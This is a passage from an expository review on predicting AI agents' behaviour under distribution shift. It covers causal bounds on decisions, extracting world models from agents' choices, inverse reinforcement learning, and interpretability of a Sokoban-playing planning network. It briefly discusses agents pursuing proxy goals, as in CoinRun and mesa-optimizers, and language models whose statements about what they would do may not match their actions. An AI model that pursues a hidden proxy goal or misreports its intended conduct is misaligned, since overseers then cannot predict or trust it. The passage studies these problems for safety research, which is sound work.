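The next assumption is that the agent is grounded, meaning that for every decision it could take, its model gives the right probabilities for everything observable in the training environment. This is reasonable for an agent that learned there by trial and error. The model's rules need not be the true ones, as long as they produce the right probabilities.

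An agent is weakly predictable under a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative is better according to every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for some safety purposes, since the observer may only need to know that the agent will not take one particular dangerous action.

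### A medical agent with two possible models

The main example is an AI agent that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and the agent aims for the highest average Y. Blood pressure, Z, also affects Y and is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in traits such as fitness and attitudes to health, but nobody can observe a patient's type. Someone now proposes to use the agent for people who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 for all of them.

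Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models, A and B in the table, that agree on every outcome in training. Each pair of numbers gives Y under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

| Patient type | Z in training | Y in training | Y with the drug, model A | Y with the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
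| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In training, treatment 1 does better, and an agent with either model prefers it. For patients on the drug, an agent with model A expects 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it stays with treatment 1. An agent with model B expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it switches. A record of an agent's choices in training, however long, would not show which model it has.

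The two models' predictions differ only for types 2, 3 and 5. These patients all had Z = 0 in training, so nobody has seen how they do when Z = 1. Types 1 and 4 already had Z = 1, so the drug changes nothing for them and the predictions must be the same.

We can use this to work out the range of every model that fits the data. Types 1 and 4 make up 0.4 of the patients. Both do well on treatment 1, which adds 0.4 to its average, but only type 4 does well on treatment 0, which adds 0.2. The remaining 0.6 of patients could do anything. In the worst case for treatment 1, they all do badly on it and well on treatment 0, and the advantage of treatment 1 is

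0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

In the worst case for treatment 0, they all do badly on it and well on treatment 1, and the advantage of treatment 0 is

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other has a positive advantage even in its worst case. Both worst-case advantages are negative, so the observer can rule out neither. Model B is the worst case for treatment 1. With no data, both numbers would be −1, so the record gives the observer some information, but too little to predict the choice.

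The general theorem has the same form when the observer knows nothing else about the patient. Let P_d(z) be the probability, in training, that the shifted variable has its new value z when the agent takes decision d, and let P_d(z, Y=1) be the probability that it has this value and the outcome is good. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y=1) − P_d*(z, Y=1) > 1 − P_d*(z)

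The left side is d's lead among training cases that resembled the new environment, and the right side is the share of training cases that did not. In an invented example where the new environment has Z = 1, 90% of training patients had Z = 1, 70% of all training patients had Z = 1 and did well on treatment 1, and 50% had Z = 1 and did well on treatment 0. The lead of 0.2 is larger than the 0.1 share of patients without Z = 1, so the agent will not choose treatment 0. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the share of cases unlike the new environment was 1 and no lead could have exceeded it.

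The agent cannot learn from its training data what the drug does to types 2, 3 and 5 either. Its beliefs about those effects depend on how its architecture and learning algorithm fill gaps in the data. A forecaster who had studied similar agents, as Brown and Young did in their mazes, might therefore predict a choice that the agent's own record does not determine.

The bounds also cover every model that fits, however contrived. Bellot and colleagues mention this as a possible limitation and contrast their approach with work that gives each candidate model a probability. Someone with good reason to think model A is far more likely than model B could predict treatment 1 with some confidence, though without a guarantee.

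### What narrows the range

The table below shows how the results of the medical example depend on its assumptions. Each treatment's number is the minimum advantage over the other treatment that the stated assumptions guarantee. A treatment is ruled out only when the other has a positive number. In the last two rows, which involve a shift, the numbers are for patients with Z = 1.

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
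|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded, and the drug sets Z to 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the agent's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent pursues a proxy that is closely tied to Y | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The same, but nothing ties the proxy to Y | −1 | −1 |
| Something has changed Z, and 90% of the new patients have Z = 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something has changed Z, and nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

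The last row is an instance of a general theorem. If the agent learns that the rule for some variable has changed but not how it changed, the observer cannot rule anything out, whatever the training record contains. Data on the new population help, as in the second-to-last row, where the agent moves from a mostly young group of patients, 40% of whom had Z = 1, to an older group, 90% of whom do. If everyone in the older group had Z = 1, the bounds would be the same as in the first row. The formula for this case is not exact, so an agent may be predictable even when the formula does not show it.

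Watching the agent in more environments can also narrow the range. Suppose a shift affects both blood pressure and diet, and the observer has seen the agent in a clinic that controlled its patients' diet. The observer can calculate the best and worst cases for each decision in each environment and keep the tightest bounds. Another environment therefore cannot make the forecast worse, provided the agent is grounded there too.

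The proxy rows concern an agent that has learned its own idea of health, Y*, which may differ from the recorded marker Y. Assume that whenever the marker is good, Y* is also good with probability at least α. The lowest advantage of treatment 1 is then α × 0.4 − 1, and that of treatment 0 is α × 0.2 − 1. These are −0.64 and −0.82 when α is 0.9, and both are −1 when α is 0. The observer does not need to know how the marker and the proxy relate in the new environment, because the bounds allow for every possibility. Bellot and colleagues take this to suggest that we can bound the behaviour of agents with slightly wrong goals. The example is less encouraging, because its bounds exclude only extreme preferences and do not rule out either treatment. Even when α is 1, the lowest advantage of treatment 1 is −0.6 rather than −0.4, because the assumption does not restrict Y* for patients whose marker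 is bad.

Partial knowledge of the causal structure also helps. The problem in the example is that patients with Z = 0 may differ in hidden ways from those with Z = 1. If we knew that blood pressure and the outcome had no hidden common causes among patients of the same age group, patients with Z = 1 could represent others in their age group, and the bounds would be strictly tighter. The agent would have to know this too, since the forecast concerns its beliefs.

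Some other beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour. For example, one definition of fairness requires that a patient's expected outcome would have been the same had the patient belonged to a different group. An observer can never tell from an agent's behaviour whether its model satisfies this definition, because the possible values of the difference between the two expected outcomes always span a range of width 1 that includes zero.

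### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. This looks like the opposite of the conclusion in the paper on the limits of prediction, which three of the four also wrote.

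Their environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out the steps of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent has to satisfy a regret condition for every goal up to some depth n:

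P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The condition is only about competence and does not require the agent to have consistent preferences.

To find the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the observer sets the agent a goal with two options. Both options require the agent to go to s and take action a repeatedly. The agent succeeds on the first option if the result is s′ at most r times, and on the second if it is s′ more than r times. The agent's opening action commits it to one option, so the choice reveals which option is more likely to succeed. The observer repeats this with increasing values of r and notes the value at which the agent switches options.

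Suppose the true probability is 0.35 and there are 20 tries. The chance of at most 6 successes is about 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is about 60%, so the best possible agent switches at r = 7, and 7/20 = 0.35. An agent with δ = 0.2 that never chooses at random would have to switch at the same point, because the wrong option at r = 6 or r = 7 would give it less than 80% of the best possible chance.

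In general, if P is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.11. It shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals, even if the agent often fails at them. The bound is less useful for rare events. For P = 0.01 and the same n and δ, it is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent may not know whether the event ever happens. This matters for forecasting because a distribution shift often makes rare events common.

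Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is good only at goals it can achieve with its next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. They then tried a simplified extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the regret condition, but the extraction still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

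*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent sees imperfectly, provided that δ is below one half. Randomness makes the switching point less precise. In the example with 20 tries and δ = 0.2, an agent that randomises could switch anywhere from r = 6 to r = 8. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, so the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

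Cifuentes points out that the goals in the extension refer to the true states, so an agent that cannot tell the states apart may achieve a goal without knowing it. Because there is no time limit, such an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first action. It must know a probability and do some arithmetic, but it need not plan a route. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for slowness might make the theorem false.

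*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any single δ can describe a real agent. If an agent responds only to the current state and the goal, without randomising, and is not optimal, it will violate any given δ on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore tests one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. This suits agents whose success depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website. For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.04. But the procedure checks the estimate against the true probability, so it can certify what an agent knows only about environments that the tester already understands.

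### Why both results can be true

A perfect extraction would not distinguish the two models in the medical example. If we treat the choice of treatment as the action and the pair (Z, Y) as the resulting state, the extraction gives the probability of each pair under each treatment. For example, treatment 1 leads to Z = 1 and Y = 1 in 40% of patients. Models A and B agree on all these probabilities because both fit the training data. The extraction therefore gives only what the grounding assumption already provides, and it does not determine the forecast for patients on the drug.

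Richens and colleagues explain that when two features of an environment vary together, the transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either one causing the other. An agent can pursue any goal optimally in that environment without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know once somebody changes one feature independently of the other. Adapting to new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model.

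For the warehouse robot, this means that success at many varied delivery tasks is good evidence that it knows how the warehouse works and could handle a new combination of stops. That success is poor evidence about what the robot expects when someone moves the charging points away from the delivery desks. Watching it through many such rearrangements would be better evidence, but would leave fewer of them to forecast.

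Internal evidence could in principle distinguish model A from model B, which no amount of training behaviour can do. Richens and colleagues compare extraction from behaviour with methods that read a network's activations. Extraction works when the weights are secret and, unlike a probe, needs no new training for each agent. However, an agent that plans badly may know more about its environment than its choices reveal, and a probe might find this knowledge. They also warn that researchers often confirm that an agent uses an internal model by altering the model and checking that the agent adapts sensibly, which is circular in that it comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal model.

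The theorems limit what a forecaster can predict without testing the agent on the relevant case. If the forecaster could describe a patient on the drug to the agent and see what it prescribes, that one well-chosen case would settle the matter, as the blue door would in the maze.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Richens and colleagues take the agent's goal as given and work out its model of the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning instead takes the environment and the behaviour as given and infers the reward that the agent is pursuing. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Stuart Russell observed in 1998 and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good and so fits any behaviour.

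Part of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change what the agent does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational and distinguish it from experimental ambiguity, which arises because the observer has seen too few environments. Representational ambiguity is unavoidable, though in some ways superficial, but an observer who can choose the environments can remove experimental ambiguity. In one of the settings they study, a small number of environments is enough. Cao and colleagues show that if an agent acts somewhat randomly, an observer who sees its behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant.

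These results explain why changing the environment by moving the coin was so informative. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most existing methods were designed to reproduce good behaviour in the environments they were given, not to generalise to new tasks. A reward that reproduces an agent's past behaviour perfectly may therefore predict its future behaviour badly.

All of this assumes that the agent pursues its reward well. If we don't know how rational it is, the ambiguity gets worse. An agent that walks up to a red vase may want the vase, or it may want the door and be bad at recognising doors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to resolve this. Simplicity might fail because "it wants to do exactly what it does, and does it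 perfectly" is a short explanation of any behaviour, but gives us no information about what the agent values.

Different combinations of preferences and mistakes can explain the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to satisfy the agent's preferences. It matters less for prediction, where explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation are equally good. But an observer who has seen only the training environment may not be able to distinguish explanations that predict different behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent that wants vases and one that mistakes vases for doors may behave differently only when the lighting improves. The usual remedy is to assume a particular relation between preferences and behaviour. *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that any simple relation will be wrong in practice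 for people, which may lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

### Whether real agents meet the assumptions

The theorems on predictability assume that the agent always takes the best action according to one consistent model. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that current agents do not satisfy the rationality axioms behind this assumption, so they require only that the agent be competent. Bellot and colleagues relax the assumption by supposing that the agent reliably rejects a decision only when an alternative is better by some margin λ. The observer then needs a lead that exceeds the unseen share by more than λ. If λ is large, the observer can rule out very little, even after watching the agent for a long time.

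Competence is easier to measure than rationality, but a good average score does not by itself meet the regret condition. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which the performance of agents built on language models varies greatly from one environment to another. Some transformers, the networks behind language models, also do well on a task despite having a faulty model of it. These findings are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires success on a varied set of goals, many steps deep, but they mean that a high benchmark score is not enough to apply it.

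Utility is harder to observe outside a laboratory. The medical agent has a marker that anyone can record. For a general assistant that learned from people's ratings, the nearest equivalent is the rating, but the assistant may have learned to pursue something that only correlates with it. The proxy bounds require a value for α, which is how often the agent's own idea of success agrees with the rating, and nobody can measure that from the ratings alone. The regret condition does not help, because it establishes that an agent can achieve the goals it receives, but not what it would pursue if its instructions were unclear.

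Bellot and colleagues list further limits. Their models have no feedback loops, so the bounds may mislead when a system's actions change its later inputs, as most agents' actions do. The bounds also assume unlimited data and an agent that only maximises expected utility, whereas developers may train a system never to take certain actions, whatever the benefit. Finally, the bounds do not use a system's statements about what it would do, a kind of behavioural evidence that language models supply in abundance. An observer could ask the system what it would do if the drug set every patient's blood pressure to 1, but its answer might not match what it would then prescribe.

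## A Sokoban-playing network whose plans can be read

Two agents can behave alike in training but expect different things outside it, in which case only their internals could tell them apart. Researchers have studied the internals of one planning agent, a small neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, unusually closely. They can read from its activations which way it will push each box, often dozens of moves ahead. They can also change its plans and explain in part how its weights produce them. This makes it a good case for comparing predictions from an agent's behaviour with what researchers learned from its internals.

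### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked squares called targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves. In most of the experiments below, a level has four boxes and four targets on a 10 by 10 board with walls around the edge.

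Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the original network at DeepMind and described it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Game programs that plan usually contain a model of the game and a procedure that uses it to search through possible moves. Some earlier networks had the outline of such a procedure built into their architecture. Guez and colleagues built in neither a model nor a search procedure, and rewarded their network for solving levels to see whether it would learn to plan anyway.

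Each of the network's three layers holds 32 grids of numbers in memory, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. The network updates each number by combining the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using a small table of weights, called a kernel, that is the same for every square. Information therefore travels one square per update, except for a summary of the whole board that the network also passes along. The three layers run three times before each move, and the memory carries over to the next move. A final layer turns the grids into a choice of up, down, left or right.

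### What its play suggested

Guez and colleagues used an openly behaviourist test of planning. They argued that if a network learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, it would be odd to deny that it plans just because it contains no explicit look-ahead. They therefore looked for three properties that a planner should have: it should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data, and do better with more computing time.

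The Sokoban network solved 99% of new levels of the ordinary kind. When trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer that ran once per move.

They also tested it outside its training distribution, on levels with more than four boxes. With seven boxes on a board of the same size, its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller version. An earlier agent that did contain a learned model of the game lost 34%.

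To test whether extra thinking time helped, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. This raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy with 1.29 million parameters and found a gain of 4.7% from six such steps. A simpler network whose memory was not laid out like the board gained nothing from waiting.

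This is good behavioural evidence. A machine like Block's, which looks up stored replies, would gain nothing from waiting either, so the network must be working something out. But Bush and colleagues pointed out that complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour without any plan. The argument about a near-perfect imitator also depends on which levels it is near-perfect on. An imitator that matches a planner on every level in the test set may still differ from it on other levels, which are the ones a forecaster asks about.

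### Probing, watching and intervening

Bush and colleagues trained another copy of the network and studied it in three stages. They first guessed that a Sokoban planner would need to represent, for each square, which way the next box to leave it would go and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. The right answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so they are known only after the level is over.

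They then trained probes to predict these answers from the 32 numbers that a layer stores at the square in question. A probe gives each answer k a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns. The highest score wins. The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the picture of the board, so the network had already worked out much of what they were reading. Giving the probes a 3 by 3 patch of squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plans for a square at that square.

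In the second stage, Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows and watched them change as the network ran. The arrows formed chains that joined boxes to targets. Some chains grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the arrows first showed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate. They also show examples in which the plans adapted to extra boxes or to walls that appeared during play, neither of which occurred in training.

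The third stage tested whether the agent acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box, and the agent normally took the short one. To change its plan, they added a probe's weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

This raises the score for answer k at that square. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of the same size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route in 200 levels of each type.

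| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random weights varied widely. They were well above zero in most cases, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can push the agent off it. The trained probes did much better, so the plans they read affect what the agent does. However, the handcrafted levels were simple, and all 200 of each type came from rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

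Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, using about 24,000 positions from the most difficult levels. They changed the activations only as much as they needed to bring the score of the chosen direction up to a set value α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Using the probe weights to edit the network's activations, and so its plan for a box, changed the box's next move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without leaving the box obviously stuck. For the agent's own path, the figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although the probes predicted that path fairly well. A probe can therefore predict a plan fairly well without identifying the activations that control it.

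When the researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. They suggest that changing one square at a time left contradictory information at the other squares.

### Predictions fifty moves ahead

In the 2024 experiments, the probe for boxes correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Few observers of the game could do as well from the opening position, so reading the plan is useful for forecasting play on a particular level. But the forecast depends on the network's activations on that level, so it cannot show how the network will do on a new kind of level until the network has been run on one.

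The probes also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the agent was gaining time to plan. The decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during circles, compared with 1.37 at matched points in other levels. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When they trained new copies that lost fewer points for standing still than for moving, the copies replaced many of their circling steps with standing still.

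Only observing the plan's growth required access to the network's activations. An observer with a good hypothesis could have run the other two experiments without it. The reason for the circling matters for prediction, because an agent that circles while planning should circle more on levels where early mistakes do more harm, whereas a faulty one might circle on any level.

### A plan forming on a small board

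In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same research group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels without using probes. They found that many of them, which they call path channels, represent the plan directly. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel at some square means that a box on that square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

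In the paper's example of how the network builds a plan, a box has a target below it and to its right. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes are equally good.

1. Kernels that read the picture put positive numbers in the path channels next to the box and next to the target. Both routes are already faintly visible after the first run through the layers.
2. Other kernels extend these short pieces. The kernel for a rightward push copies activation one square to the right, which is where the push would take the box. A matching kernel works backward from the target.
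3. Weaker kernels pass activation from the "down" channels to the "right" channels and the reverse, which lets a route turn a corner. Because they are weaker, a route tends to go straight on until something blocks it.
4. Negative contributions at the target and at walls keep the routes from running on past them.
5. At the square where the box stands, the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other. The "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly, so it wins by the end of the network's second step, and the extension kernels carry the result along the rest of the route.

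The researchers call step 5 a winner-takes-all mechanism. To check this, they set the kernels connecting the two directions to zero, and both routes stayed active. The kernels in step 2 amount to a partial world model because they encode where a box ends up after a push. The model is implicit because nobody designed the kernels to do this.

The same kernels can also undo a bad route. In a larger level, a chain growing backward from the target went straight up at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The second wall produced negative activation, which spread back along the chain and weakened it until the other branch at the junction took over. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and its plan ran through the wall.

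To measure how much the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what each group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore carry most of the plan from one step to the next, although the others contribute something. Directly changing the box channels altered the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, and directly changing the agent channels did so in 53.2%. When the changes were made using probes, the figures were 82.5% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that only correlate with the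 plan.

### Whether this is search

The studies differ on what to call this process. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several possible plans, complete or partial, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with what they called low confidence, that the network does not do this. They had found no sign that it represents several plans at once, and their probe for the value of a plan had failed. Thinking time also did not help most on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. They noted that the network might be searching in some other way.

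Bush and colleagues concluded that the network does something very like a bidirectional search, working forward from boxes and backward from targets in parallel. They based this on examples of plans forming, which they presented as qualitative evidence. The 2025 study supports their conclusion by identifying the kernels that extend the plans. It also answers the first doubt raised in 2024 by showing two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects one.

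It only partly resolves the doubt about value. The strength of a route's activation behaves somewhat like an estimate of the route's value, because targets strengthen it and walls weaken it. But training penalised every step, so a good estimate would also favour shorter routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activation strength does not reflect route length at all. The network still usually takes the shorter route, because activation spreads about one square at a time and a short route generally connects first.

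In one test, researchers gave the network a level where a box could reach the target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They set the network's starting memory so that both routes were two squares from completion, and the network chose the longer one, which had built up stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore takes the first good connection it forms, which in ordinary levels is nearly always the shorter route.

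This resembles the proxy goals in CoinRun, though it does much less harm. By taking the longer route, the agent would lose about 0.6 points in extra pushes, compared with the 10 points it earns for finishing a level. An observer of ordinary play who said that the agent prefers short routes would have been right almost every time. The internal study shows when this should fail. For example, since the kernels for turning are weaker than those for going straight, the network might choose a straighter long route over a crooked short one. Anyone could test this prediction on ordinary boards without altering the network's memory.

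Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the network settles whether an agent can be a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. There is strong evidence that the network forms, compares and discards plans, but weaker evidence that it represents an objective internally. It marks the targets, and its kernels connect boxes to them, but nobody has found a separate goal that one could change while leaving the planning intact. For a forecaster, what the network does when two routes compete matters more than whether it counts as a mesa-optimizer.

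### Predictions on larger boards

Larger boards offer the clearest comparison between the two kinds of evidence. The behavioural record gave only indirect guidance about them, because the original network's final layer accepts only 10 by 10 boards. Someone who knew only how the network played might have inferred from the seven-box result that it would cope fairly well with bigger problems, and from the thinking-time result that more thinking time would make up for longer routes.

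In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used their findings about the network's internals to run it on larger boards. The layers before the final one apply the same kernels everywhere, so they can process a board of any size. The researchers had found that the last of these layers already represents the agent's next move. They replaced the final layer with a small readout that combines probe predictions from all the squares. On medium-difficulty levels, the readout chose the same move as the original layer 77.9% of the time.

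They then tried levels from a public collection, with these results:

| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. The prediction that its planning would carry over was partly right, but the network failed on most large levels. It also failed on more than half of the levels that fitted the original board, so size was not the only obstacle. Some of these failures may come from the readout, which sometimes chose a different move from the original layer, and others from the levels being harder.

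Zig-zag levels are simpler and isolate the effect of size. The route runs back and forth along alleys, and adding and lengthening alleys makes the level bigger. The network solved every zig-zag level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upward, however long it had to think. The hopeful inference from the thinking-time result was therefore wrong here. A purely behavioural test found the exact point of failure, but only after the internal work had made it possible to run the network on such boards.

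The 2025 study attributes the failure to activation in the path channels, which fades as a route gets longer, so waiting does not help. On a 40 by 40 level, routes could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network had only ever needed kernels strong enough for a small board. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the memory by a constant. According to their appendix, a factor of 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, as well as a 40 by 40 version of a level that the unmodified network could solve only at 20 by 20. Their main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but the appendix shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, with its other activations changing chaotically.

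A rough calculation shows why the factor matters so much. Suppose 80% of the activation remains after each one-square extension, which is an invented figure. After 15 squares, about 4% (0.8^15) remains. With kernels 1.2 times as strong, 96% remains after each extension and about 54% after 15 squares. With kernels 1.4 times as strong, the figure is 112%, so the activation grows more than fivefold over 15 squares, and negative signals from walls may no longer be able to stop a bad route. The real network limits how large its activations can get and does not follow this simple rule, but the calculation fits the three outcomes.

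Most of these results were repairs to a failure on large levels that the researchers already knew about. They examined the activations to find the cause, tried several ways of strengthening the weights, and reported the one that worked best. They did not predict at what size the network would fail, or how far strengthening the weights by a given factor would extend its range. The strengthened network still fails in the same way on much larger levels.

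Still, someone who had this explanation and had measured how quickly activation fades on a 10 by 10 board could have predicted a limit on the length of routes, and that more thinking time would not remove it. Behavioural evidence from small boards would not have revealed this, because no route there was long enough. The researchers also used the explanation to choose which weights to change, and this worked better than scaling up all the weights.

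Most of the predictions that researchers made and confirmed were about the effects of changes inside the network, such as what would happen if a wall's activation became positive. Mini and colleagues' predictions about the maze-solving mouse were of the same kind. Such predictions are good tests of an explanation, but confirming them is only indirect evidence that the explanation can be used to predict behaviour on new boards.

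### How far the findings extend

The network is very small by current standards, and almost all of this work concerns a single game. Sokoban suits this kind of study because the board is a grid, each move affects only nearby squares, and the network's memory has the same layout. A language model has no such grid in which to represent its plans. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network without a memory, and other researchers have found signs of look-ahead in a chess network. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more copies of the Sokoban network, each trained from a different random starting point, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

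Their account of the network is also incomplete. They could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot explain when the agent switches from one box to another, as it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the network selects for no reason they can see. A forecaster would need to understand this sensitivity, because a new board always differs in many small ways.

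*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gives some idea of how easily others could reach the same findings. Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. The AI agents worked in a shared research environment called Station, without access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' paper. Du and Chung divided that paper's findings into 11 parts, and the AI agents recovered 8.33 on average (75.8%). They did best on the findings from probing and worse on the interventions, and they did not discover that the network plans in both directions.

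This partial re-derivation is weaker than an independent replication. Chung is an author of both papers, and a language model scored the results, although a blinded expert largely agreed with its scores. The models behind the agents may also have been trained on the 2025 paper. But two other AI research systems given the same task recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings, so having the trained network and the question was not enough. Du and Chung think those systems did badly partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on. Bush and colleagues started with a good guess about what a Sokoban planner would represent, and such a guess is much harder to make when a system's task is less well understood.

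## Go and chess programs on unusual positions

Researchers needed several studies to establish that the Sokoban network plans, but we already know that the strongest Go and chess programs do, because their programmers wrote the planning procedure. These programs therefore show how much it helps a forecaster to be certain that a system plans.

### Planning by construction

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Programs of this type contain a neural network with two outputs. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, and the value head estimates who will win.

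A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore future moves. It follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and adds the estimated value to the averages for every move on the line. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest score, which in the basic version is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

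Here Q is the average value the search has found so far through that move, P is the policy head's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, and c is a constant. After a fixed number of these steps, called visits, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. Training adjusts the policy head to better match the search's visit counts and the value head to better match the final results of the games.

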